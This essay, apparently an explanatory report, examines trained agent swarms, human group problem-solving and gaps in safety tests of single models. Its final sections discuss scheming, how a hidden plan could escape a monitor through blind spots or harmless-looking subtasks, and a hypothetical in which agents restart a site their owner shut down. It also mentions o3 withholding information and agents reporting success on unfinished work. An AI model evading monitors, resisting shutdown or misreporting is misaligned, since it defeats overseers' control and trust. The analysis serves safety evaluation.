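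The remaining 3.5 points on BrowseComp could reflect better organization or simply more work, because the two systems did not have equal budgets. The orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000. *Kimi K2.5* also reports that the swarm beat context clearing with far fewer critical steps, but ten subagents working in parallel add no more critical steps than one.

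In Moonshot's tests on WideSearch, Claude Opus 4.5 working without subagents scored 76.2 percent, higher than a single K2.5 agent but lower than the K2.5 swarm. The swarm led Opus by less than 3 points, on tasks that divide easily into separate searches.

The evidence that the swarm saves time is better. A single agent took about 3 times as long as the swarm to reach a WideSearch score of 30 percent, and about 4.5 times as long to reach 70 percent. The single agent's time rose steeply with the target score, while the swarm's stayed fairly low. Moonshot's help page opens by describing the swarm as about 4.5 times faster, which is the top of this range.

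All these comparisons are between a trained swarm and a single agent. To measure what the training contributed, Moonshot would also have to compare the trained orchestrator with one that had the same tools but relied on a good prompt instead of the training. Anthropic's 2025 team of research agents, which was coordinated by prompts alone, had already done much better than a single agent.

### Later models and Epoch's forecast

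Moonshot released the next version, K2.6, in April 2026 and raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300. Verdent, a software company, reports that the new swarm scored 86.3 percent on BrowseComp and notes that Moonshot did not disclose what it had changed in training. The Decoder reports a score of 83.2 percent for K2.6 without mentioning the swarm. If that score came from a single agent with context management, the swarm was ahead by about 3 points, a margin similar to K2.5's. In that case, the single agent also beat the K2.5 swarm from three months earlier by nearly 5 points.

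Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the next model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, reports 91.2 percent on BrowseComp and gives no swarm score. K3 has a context window of a million tokens and scored 90.4 percent without any context management. For finding single obscure facts, a larger model with a longer context has made most of the swarm's original advantage unnecessary. According to the help page, K3 now runs the swarm too, and the method is still parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The swarm remains useful for jobs with hundreds of separate parts. In one of Moonshot's examples, K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events.

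Epoch AI was right about the timing, but its prediction that hand-written coordination would fade has come only partly true. Anthropic's thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits the prediction because the lead agent divided the work without being given a method, though general ability could explain this as well as special training could. The recursive model that researchers trained on short tasks in November 2026 also fits. But Cursor's database teams improved greatly in July because people redesigned their harness.

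Epoch also expected agents to learn to share ideas and avoid interfering with one another's work. Moonshot's method doesn't train these skills. Each subagent reports only to the orchestrator, and the subagents don't learn during training.

Epoch's main argument for teams was that several contexts can make good use of more tokens than one can. Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, gives an example in its documentation. A single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 percent of a collection of files, and 95 percent of those tokens came from rereading its own transcript. A swarm running K2.6 covered the whole collection with 5.6 million tokens for about $6.70, against a projected $1,800 for the single agent. Much of that difference would disappear if the single agent cleared its context after each file. Doubleword also notes that its harness can run any model that uses tools,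 so a swarm doesn't require special training.

### Learning to work with partners that never change

Freezing the subagents makes training stable, but it may limit what the orchestrator learns. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual ways of training AI leave out what cooperation requires. They call the usual approach *solipsistic* because it treats everything outside the agent as fixed. A model learns from old text and then from a frozen reward model, and developers judge it on benchmarks that don't react to it.

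In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, and the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. This probability doesn't depend on the agent's general way of behaving, its *policy* $\pi$. Once people and other AI systems notice the policy and adapt to it, the agent faces different odds:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \neq P(s' \mid s,a).$$

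Trivedi and colleagues imagine three booking services in San Francisco whose AI systems learn to reserve tables they may not need. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its own job well, yet restaurants stand empty while hundreds of people can't get a table. The harder an agent exploits a pattern in other people's behavior, the sooner those people have reason to change it, so predicting the old pattern well doesn't solve the problem.

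They also point out that developers often make multi-agent problems manageable by treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Moonshot does this with its frozen subagents. The orchestrator can learn which instructions get good results from a particular kind of subagent, as it would learn to use a search engine, but it gets no practice with a partner that is also learning.

How much this matters depends on the partners. The subagents in a finished swarm also have fixed weights and no interests of their own, so the orchestrator works under much the same conditions as in training. Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can produce cooperation when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly and can punish bad behavior. A company that runs all the agents in a team can arrange this, but it can't for agents that belong to its competitors. So their argument is stronger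 for agents with different owners than for copies under one orchestrator.

That paper is a position paper, and the evidence from the information-sharing game described earlier is mixed, since some models withheld information and others mostly shared it. Training all members of a team together would give them practice with partners that adapt, but it would bring back the difficulties with assigning credit and keeping training stable that led Moonshot to freeze the subagents.

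### Whether a weak model remains inside the system

After training, copies of the same model can plan a job, do each part and merge the results. One K2.5 agent may fail on a question that a swarm of K2.5 agents answers. That could mean the swarm is more capable than the model, or that K2.5 could already answer the question and the single-agent test didn't show it.

On the second reading, a test of K2.5 with its delegation tools measures what K2.5 can do. The harness supplies two delegation tools from Moonshot, which contain no plan for any particular task. The orchestrator decides how to divide the task and which subagent does each part, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that skill. Calling a subagent is therefore much like written reasoning, since both get more computation out of the same weights. People don't usually describe a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens as a weak model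 inside a stronger system.

However, each instance still has a context window of 256,000 tokens and makes its own mistakes. Without the subagents, the extra ability is gone, even though the weights are the same. The result also depends on choices made outside training, such as how many subagents an operator is willing to pay for. When Moonshot raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300, a test with 100 no longer covered everything a customer could run. On this view, a score applies only to the combination of model, harness and budget that was tested.

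The disagreement is partly about what "without the subagents" means. It could mean that only one instance may run at a time, but it can clear its context and do each subagent's job in turn. The same weights then receive the same prompts, so the answers should be just as good but take longer to produce. It could also mean that one instance has to do everything in one continuous context, which takes away the fresh contexts as well. K2.5's BrowseComp results suggest that losing the fresh contexts explains most of the gap between working with and without subagents. So training has taught the model some of the skill of organizing work, but to use that skill it still needs a harness that supplies fresh contexts and enough compute to run them.

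### Experiments that could separate the two answers

Researchers could test whether an orchestrator's skill depends on directing its own copies by replacing the subagents with another company's model that does equally well on its own. If the score fell, part of the skill would be specific to the copies' habits, but if it held up, the orchestrator would have learned to divide work in a way that suits any competent model. The replacement has to be equally able because a weaker model could lower the score just by doing its subtasks worse.

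To save computation, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. This suggests that some of what the orchestrator learned carried over, but *Kimi K2.5* gives no scores from before and after the switch. The earlier results, from orchestrators not trained to direct subagents, conflict on how much the subagents' strength matters.

Freezing one role at a time would locate the effect of training more exactly. Let $S(o,w)$ be the score with orchestrator $o$ and workers $w$, where each can be the model from before training (0) or after it (1). The quantity

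$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0)$$

shows how much of the gain appears only when both roles use the trained model. Suppose the old model scores 50 in both roles, 62 with a trained orchestrator and 54 with trained workers. If the trained model scores 66 in both roles, the result is zero, and the two improvements simply add up. If it scores 76, then 10 points depend on the trained copies working together, which no test of a single role would reveal.

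Moonshot's training results partly answer the question for the orchestrator, since accuracy rose even though Moonshot wasn't training the subagents. But some of the rise may have come from switching to larger subagents, and some from the orchestrator getting better at doing searches itself. A full test would require the checkpoint from before this training, and Moonshot released only the finished model.

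The most direct experiment would run the trained orchestrator alone with as many tokens as the whole swarm uses, once in a continuous context and once with permission to clear its context and work on the parts of the task in turn. If the second version matched the swarm, the subagents would be saving time without adding ability. The closest published comparisons show gaps of 3.5 points for K2.5 and about 3 for K2.6, but neither equalized the total computation. K2.5's weights are public, so researchers outside Moonshot could run both this experiment and the one that replaces the subagents.

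## Groups of people as evidence

Companies of ordinary engineers, machinists and accountants regularly design and build airliners, which no single person could do. Each person understands only a small part of the aircraft, but they can build all of it when their work is organized. Organizing copies of a weaker model might likewise produce a more capable system.

Aircraft companies can do this for several reasons. Their employees know different things, since experts on wing flutter and on brakes have each spent years on their subject. Together they work far more hours than one person could in a lifetime. Drawings and records preserve decisions after the people who made them have left, and tests catch many of the mistakes. Copies of one model can also work many hours, and a harness can give them records and tests. The copies all have the same knowledge, but they have less need for different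 knowledge, because a single model has already read about both flutter and brakes. How far the airliner example applies to copies therefore depends on which of these ingredients matters most.

### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov began an internet game against anyone who wanted to play. After each of his moves, people around the world voted on the reply, and Microsoft, the host, played the move with the most votes. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000. Four coaches, all strong players aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move, and anyone could discuss the game on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he often couldn't tell who was ahead. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an earlier crowd that was much less coordinated.

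Voting on chess moves worked even though many of the voters were weak players. The physicist Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that on one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. Such votes did little harm because they were scattered across many moves. Suppose half of 5,000 voters pick at random from 30 moves and the other half split evenly between the two good ones. Each bad move gets about 83 votes and each good one about 1,333. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so their bad votes could go to the same move.

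Most of the thinking happened before the votes. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, kept a public *analysis tree*, a record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for each, which saved people from studying lines that others had already refuted. On move 16, for example, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman e-mailed her a correction to one of her evaluations, which led her to consider the move the World then played.

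The World's most admired move, its tenth, started with one person. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) recount that Krush found it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. She checked it with her trainers and told another coach that she would propose it, and it narrowly won the vote. From then until move 50, the World played every move she recommended, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

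Nielsen concludes that the team became stronger than any of its members because Krush brought everyone's best ideas together. A chess player who commented on his essay credited Krush and Khalifman instead. The commenter also pointed out that having a day per move removes much of a champion's advantage in fast calculation, and guessed that three ordinary grandmasters working together at that pace would be favorites against Kasparov. Marko and Haworth partly support the commenter, since they count only 10 to 20 regular, respected analysts on the forum. Both sides agree that a group can play better than its members, but disagree about how many people it takes. A game between Kasparov and Krush alone, with a day per move and a chess program, would settle how much the group added, but nobody arranged one.

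Marko and Haworth blamed the World's loss largely on the voting. On moves 51 and 52 the World rejected Krush's advice, amid claims that some people had voted many times, and on move 58 her recommendation arrived late because of an e-mail failure. But later computer analysis, which covers every position with seven pieces, shows that the game was still a draw until move 54, when the World made the losing move on the recommendation of Krush and the forum. The other three coaches had proposed two different moves, and either would have held the draw. Following one trusted coordinator had kept the World to a consistent plan for months, but it also led the World to play her losing move.

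### Programming in ten-minute turns

The chess players could all see the whole board. In many proposals for AI teams, each member has the harder task of working on a small piece without seeing the rest. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version, in which a man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine that answers just as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If every copy asks ten questions, there are a million copies six levels down, and each does only a little work.

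In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. They aimed to train AI on tasks too large for a person to do or judge alone, while still using people's judgment to define a good answer.

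The method worked on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items has happened up to 63 times. If $\sigma^k(x)$ is the position of item $x$ after $k$ shuffles, then

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big),$$

so a question about 40 shuffles becomes two questions about 20. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a program did all the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

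Ought, a research organization, used people to test *factored cognition*, which means solving a complex problem by splitting it into small parts that people can work on without knowing the whole problem. Ought (2018) describes two web applications for such experiments. Mosaic lets people answer questions by asking further questions, and Relay passes one problem along a line of people.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes trials in the autumn of 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes to read earlier players' notes and code, add to them and hand over to someone new. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

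That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is often enough time for one person to finish one. But the time was spread unevenly across problems, and 15 of them had five turns or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, and they note that practice might have helped.

The longest chain had 41 players, but a one-line bug remained in the code until the end because nobody could understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that he could do without understanding the rest.

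Like these players, the agents that wrote the C compiler started each session knowing only what was in the files. But a person takes about 20 minutes to read ten pages, twice the length of a turn, while a model reads them in seconds and uses around one percent of a million-token context window. The relay is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can take over one another's work, but stronger evidence about bugs that nobody has the job of looking for, since the textbook project had the same trouble with its wrong definitions.

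Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that participants had switched from splitting up the work itself to splitting up the job of judging an expert's work. In a later experiment, each person saw one step of a short argument about a film review and judged whether that step was valid. This exposed some bad arguments, but people disagreed about single steps so often that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

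Critics of HCH add that a very large tree could select for persuasive errors. Each person passes up the tree whichever answer seems most convincing, so a wrong but compelling claim can reach the top even if everyone is honest. Outside checks, such as experiments or proof checkers, would stop some of these claims. The recursive systems described earlier come close to HCH with a language model in Hugh's place, and they did best on problems that had a clear way to be divided.

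### Three models of organization

Economists have worked out how the structure of an organization changes its mistakes. In 1986, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of choosing projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs the approval of both a junior and a senior reviewer. In a *polyarchy*, the approval of either of two reviewers is enough, as when an inventor rejected by one company can go to another. If each reviewer approves a project with probability $p$, independently of the other, the chances of acceptance are

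$$p^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-p)^2.$$

Suppose a reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, and that each good project earns a million dollars while each bad one loses a million. The last two columns give the result for 1,000 proposals.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result if 10% are good | Result if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
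| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | −$100 million | $600 million |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | $28 million | $504 million |
| Either can approve | 96% | 36% | −$228 million | $696 million |

The hierarchy works better when most proposals are bad, and the polyarchy when most are good. Choosing the right structure improves the group's decisions without making the individual reviewers more able.

The gain depends on independent mistakes. If the two reviewers' decisions have correlation $r$, both approve with probability

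$$(1-r)\,p^2 + r\,p,$$

so a share $r$ of the difference between one reviewer and two disappears. With a correlation of 0.5, the hierarchy's profit of 28 million dollars becomes a loss of 36 million. A team that has one copy of a model review another copy's work should expect a loss of this kind, though the size depends on how different their contexts are.

Luis Garicano's model of 2000 explains why organizations have specialists. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to someone who has learned to solve rarer ones. If each worker meets one problem a day and solves it with probability $q$, and a specialist needs a fraction $h$ of a day for each problem passed up, one specialist can support

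$$n = \frac{1}{h\,(1-q)}$$

workers. When workers solve 90 percent of their problems and each question takes the specialist a tenth of a day, that is 100 workers. When they solve only half, it is 20.

This arrangement reduces the learning required, because only a few people have to study the rare problems. Copies of one model gain nothing from it, because training gave them all the same knowledge, and a problem passed upward reaches a copy no better informed than the first. A second copy may still help if it has more time or a cleaner context. Garicano's logic does apply to teams that mix weaker and stronger models, where the scarce resource is money for the stronger model's tokens. But it assumes that workers can recognize the problems they can't solve. Cursor's early agents often reported success on unfinished work, and an error that a worker doesn't notice never reaches the specialist.

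Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, described the cost of communication in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known rule, *Brooks's law*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training from those already at work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. If each pair of members has to communicate, a group of $n$ has

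$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

channels. Sixteen members have 120, 80 have 3,160 and 1,000 have 499,500. An orchestrator that handles all messages reduces the last figure to 999, but then has to deal with all of them itself. The thousand agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem avoided both problems by writing to a shared database and reading only what they needed. Krush's analysis tree did the same for the chess players.

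### Disputes about what makes a group smart

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 9, and moves ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher number. When one gets stuck, the next continues from the same place. Ten solvers chosen at random did slightly better on average than the ten that scored highest alone, because the top ten had similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

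Hong and Page also proved a theorem under the strong assumption that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, some solver in the population can improve on it. A large enough random group will then almost certainly include the solvers it needs. But a group of the best individuals picked from a huge population will consist entirely of copies of the single best solver, so it will get stuck wherever that solver does.

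In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and that it has no bearing on diversity among real people. She attributed the simulation's result to the benefits of randomness in search. In 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result also depends on the landscape of numbers being searched. When neighboring numbers were related, so that a method that worked in one place tended to work nearby, groups of the best solvers often won.

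The trivial part of the theorem is the useful one for teams of copies: ten identical solvers with no randomness do no better than one. Copies of a language model vary more than that, but where they share a blind spot, none of them can improve on the wrong answer, which violates the theorem's assumption that some member always can.

A second dispute is whether groups have a general intelligence of their own. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people working in groups. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40 percent of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence, and was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns speaking.

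Later analyses disagree. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from several such studies in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted that factor better than individual skill did. Bates and Gupta's results suggest that the surest way to improve a team is to use a better model, while those of Riedl and Woolley suggest that a better harness could also help a lot, though emotional sensitivity has no obvious equivalent among copies.

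The evidence that groups waste information is much firmer. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the groups picked the best candidate. When they divided the facts among the members to create a hidden profile, as in the later tests of AI agents, fewer than a quarter did. A 2012 review of 65 such studies found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer.

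Part of the reason is the same arithmetic that makes repeated attempts work. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent. People and AI agents both fail on these tasks, so the failure isn't specific to copies. People's failure also means that human organizations succeed despite poor discussions, helped by procedures that make people report what they know.

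### How copies differ from colleagues

The comparison between copies and employees is misleading in both directions.

| | People in a company | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Different training and experience | The same skills and blind spots |
| Learning | Improve for years on the job | Fixed weights, with notes between sessions |
| Reputation | Colleagues find out whom to trust | No copy is reliably better than another |
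| Starting work | Weeks or months to hire and train | Seconds |
| Goals | Careers and office politics | The same instructions for all |

Aircraft factories show how much learning matters. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed per aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time a factory's total output doubled. At that rate, the hundredth aircraft takes less than a quarter as much labor as the first. Copies with fixed weights can improve during a project only through better notes, tools and instructions, such as the guide that Cursor's agents wrote for one another.

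Reputation mattered in the chess game because voters had seen Krush's advice succeed and learned to follow it. A harness could also track how often each copy is right, but a copy with a better record has probably had easier questions or a better context. That record is a reason to reuse the copy's context, but it doesn't justify trusting the copy more on a new subject.

In other respects, copies are easier to organize than people. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies don't have to work at the same time, so they can do tasks that have to happen in sequence. Christiano's group also expects no trouble with incentives or politics, although OpenAI's o3 withheld information from its own copies in the information-sharing game. For the group's training method, a 10 percent improvement from using ten copies instead of one is enough, because the next round can build on the gain. But someone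 who pays for ten copies to do a job needs a larger improvement.

Copies also avoid much of the delay behind Brooks's law. A harness can start a new instance with everything in the lead agent's context, including all the project information gathered so far. No company can do this with a new employee. But the new instance also inherits the lead's mistaken assumptions, and may lose the fresh view that makes a second person useful.

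The relay participant said that handing work to strangers felt like working with himself at different times. Copies of one model may be more like one person working over a long period than like a company. One person with a thousand years and good notes would have enough time to build an airliner, and could study wing flutter when the design required it. Many copies can supply that much working time, and the model has already been trained on much of the literature, but if it can't understand some part of the problem, more copies only add more attempts at it.

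## Safety limits based on tests of single models

Many copies of a model can put in as much working time as a large company, yet developers judge how dangerous a model is mainly by testing one copy. One argument for releasing a model depends heavily on such tests. It concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly works towards goals that its developers don't want, and it goes like this:

1. To do serious harm by scheming, an AI system must understand its own situation, including how people watch it, and must plan and carry out a long project without getting caught.
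2. In tests, a single agent running this model can't do these things.
3. Nothing that people build from the model can do them either.
4. So, as far as scheming is concerned, the model is safe to release.

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a version of this argument with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They concluded that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

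Anthropic has used similar reasoning. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) argued that the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less about harms from a single act. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it couldn't undermine its own safety tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* begins its case on misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behavior. Much of the case depends on this claim, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden its misconduct. Anthropic also relies on monitoring and on evidence about how its models tend to behave, so it would still have a case without the claim,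 but a weaker one.

### The step that teams threaten

The use of teams casts doubt on step 3 but not on step 2. A system may be able to carry out a plan that is too long for any one of its instances. In the million-step puzzle, each instance made a single move, and building the C compiler took 2,000 sessions that each began with an empty context. A test of one such instance would have correctly shown that it couldn't finish the job, but would have given little evidence about whether the system could.

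But people supplied the strategy for the puzzle and most of the tests for the compiler. Those projects show that many instances can share the work of *carrying out* a long plan. They are weaker evidence that instances working together could devise a dangerous plan that none of them could devise alone.

Secrecy may even get harder as a project involves more instances. Suppose a hidden plan leaves a trace in every session, and a monitor notices each trace with probability $d$, independently of the others. The plan then survives $n$ sessions unnoticed with probability

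$$(1-d)^n.$$

If the monitor catches only one trace in 1,000, a project of 2,000 sessions still has just a 14 percent chance of escaping notice. This calculation fails if the monitor has a blind spot for the plan and so misses every trace. It also fails if the work divides into parts that look harmless, because most sessions then contain nothing to notice.

### Capable systems without a single agent

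In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that very broad capability doesn't require one agent with goals of its own. He noted that AI development already produces systems for particular tasks, such as translation or chip design. As AI automates more of this work, it can produce new services on demand. Together, the services could do nearly everything a general agent could. Each would have a bounded task and limited time and resources, and would stop when it delivered its result. A planning service could draw up a long plan and leave the choice to people.

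Drexler also thought that developers could prevent services from conspiring, for example by giving them different training and knowledge and restricting how they communicate. Most teams in this field do the opposite, with agents that run from the same weights and share files. A bounded service is also no longer bounded when a harness runs it in an endless loop, as Carlini's harness did.

Paul Christiano's amplification program, which builds a stronger system from copies of a weaker model, relied instead on the hope that trustworthy copies, each taking only a small step in a way that respects what people want, would make a trustworthy system. The argument for repeated rounds of training resembles mathematical induction, in that the last model is trustworthy if the first one is and every round preserves that trustworthiness.

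Christiano recognized that this was not automatic. A copy that goes badly wrong on one input in a million would seem very reliable in most tests. But if failures were independent, a tree of a million calls would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. He proposed combining several copies' answers so that a single failure couldn't spoil the result. This helps less if the copies fail on the same inputs.

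Neither position supports step 3. Drexler and Christiano both expected the whole system to be much more capable than its parts. They thought it could be safe because of how people build it and what its parts are trying to do. A test of one instance's planning range doesn't measure either of these.

### Plans kept in files and roles

Critics reply that a system can have a goal that none of its instances has. Suppose the theatre's shared notes contain the instruction "keep the ticket site running". One agent checks every minute that the site is up, and another starts it on a new machine if the first reports a failure. The owner discovers that the site is overcharging customers and switches it off, but a minute later the agents have it running again. Each agent would have stopped if the owner had asked it to, and neither knew that a person had caused the failure. A test of either agent alone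 wouldn't have found the plan to keep the site running, because the plan was in the notes and the division of roles.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to a group. The post cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. The post followed several incidents in which groups of agents took part in real or attempted cyberattacks.

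The result shows that a system made of trustworthy parts isn't guaranteed to be trustworthy, but it doesn't show how often such systems fail to be trustworthy in practice. The dependency graph in the Fermat project is a harmless example of a plan kept outside the agents. Shared files can hold a long plan, but agents still have to be able to follow it, and the groups that built games often couldn't merge their own changes.

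### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes how the company handles catastrophic risks. It defines its thresholds in terms of what "AI systems" can do, but it doesn't require tests with particular harnesses or with teams of models. Under its recommendations for the whole industry, the safety case may be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" when sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the recommendations call for some mix of restricted access, monitoring, tests of the ability to sabotage, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive people.

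Earlier versions were more specific about testing. The first set aside 1 percent of computation for drawing out a model's abilities and included a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. *Best-of-N*, a form of repeated sampling, is the simplest way to use many copies of a model. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations from the first year left it out, though the company thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models substantially.

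Other frameworks mention harnesses more directly, usually under the name *scaffolding*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with the best scaffolds available and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with new laws and has risk tiers for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

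The 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar aim. Its evaluators try to give a model suitable scaffolding so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build from it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to match, in their tests, the scaffolding and tools they expect in use and the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

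A team is one kind of scaffold, so these provisions, read broadly, cover teams. But a developer could test one agent in a well-made loop and claim to have complied. Under the EU wording, that claim is weakest when the company sells the team itself. If customers can start 300 subagents with one request, as Moonshot's can, then running 300 subagents is part of the expected use.

### What Anthropic measured for groups of Opus 5

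Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes two ways Anthropic tried arranging groups of agents. In one, five or ten equal agents all saw the whole task and could message one another, with one acting as lead. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of subagents, and each subagent saw only the lead's instructions.

On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, the team of ten scored 93.6 percent, 3.1 points above the best single agent. It was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, while a team of five was 5.6 times as fast. Doubling the team from five to ten saved little extra time, and costs rose with the number of agents.

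The other test was ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they can run but not read. The five-agent team took less than half as long as a single agent to pass 60 percent of the hidden tests. The lead agent with subagents reached the highest final score. Each agent had its own limit of a million tokens, so the teams could use several times as many tokens as the single agent.

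Another result in the same document matters more for safety limits. Anthropic ran a single agent on ProgramBench five times in a row, starting each session with an empty context and the code left by the previous one.

| Model | After one session | After five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |

After five sessions, Opus 4.8 had passed more tests than the stronger Mythos 5 had after one. A limit based on a single session would therefore underestimate what the weaker model can do, even though no two instances ran at the same time.

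All these results appear in the chapter on general capabilities. In the chapter on catastrophic risk, Anthropic describes a process that begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". The team tests measured search and programming, so they don't show whether a team is better than one agent at deceiving people or evading a monitor.

### The complaint about evaluations

Anderson complains that current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do or what they tend to do. The only exceptions he counts in developers' system cards are the basic group tests for Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses. He overlooks at least one other, a search test in Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 in which Opus directed subagents. But that test also measured performance on ordinary work, so the gap he describes is real.

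A developer could reply that testing a single agent with a large budget reveals nearly everything a team could do, and the equal-budget comparisons and Anthropic's search for software flaws give this some support. Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory bring out the same behavior, but objects that they can't show how a group would develop over time. Agents that influence one another can settle on something that none would have chosen alone, as copies of Llama 3.1 did in the word game, and giving one agent a larger budget doesn't test for that.

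### What a limit for systems would have to fix

To rule out a dangerous plan by a whole system, a safety limit would have to specify at least the number of instances, the total computation, the tools and the shared memory of the system that was tested.

The *number of instances* is easy to count when one company runs them all for one customer. Counting is harder when a customer opens several accounts, and nobody can control the number once the weights are public. A low count can also be misleading, because instances run one at a time can do the work of many if they leave good notes, as the five sessions on ProgramBench show.

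*Total computation* covers both cases, but testers have to choose an amount before they know what others will spend. If the price of computation halved every year, someone with the same budget could buy eight times as much after three years. Tests at realistic scale are also expensive. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem cost $300,000 for one run of one task.

*Tools* change after release. Cursor's database teams did much better with the same models in a new harness. Agents can also write their own tools, as the agents searching for software flaws did. Testers can only include the tools and harnesses that exist when they run the test.

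*Shared memory* is the hardest to define, because it can be any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a code repository, a ticket system, a public web page or even file names. Closing all of them would also prevent agents from keeping the notes and records that make long projects possible.

These quantities can substitute for one another, so a separate limit on each isn't enough. More computation may make up for fewer instances, and better notes may make up for a smaller context window. Testing three levels of each quantity in every combination takes 81 experiments, or 1,620 runs if each experiment is repeated 20 times. The total would be about $400,000 if each run cost as much as rebuilding the biology program, and nearly $500 million if each cost as much as the Fermat project.

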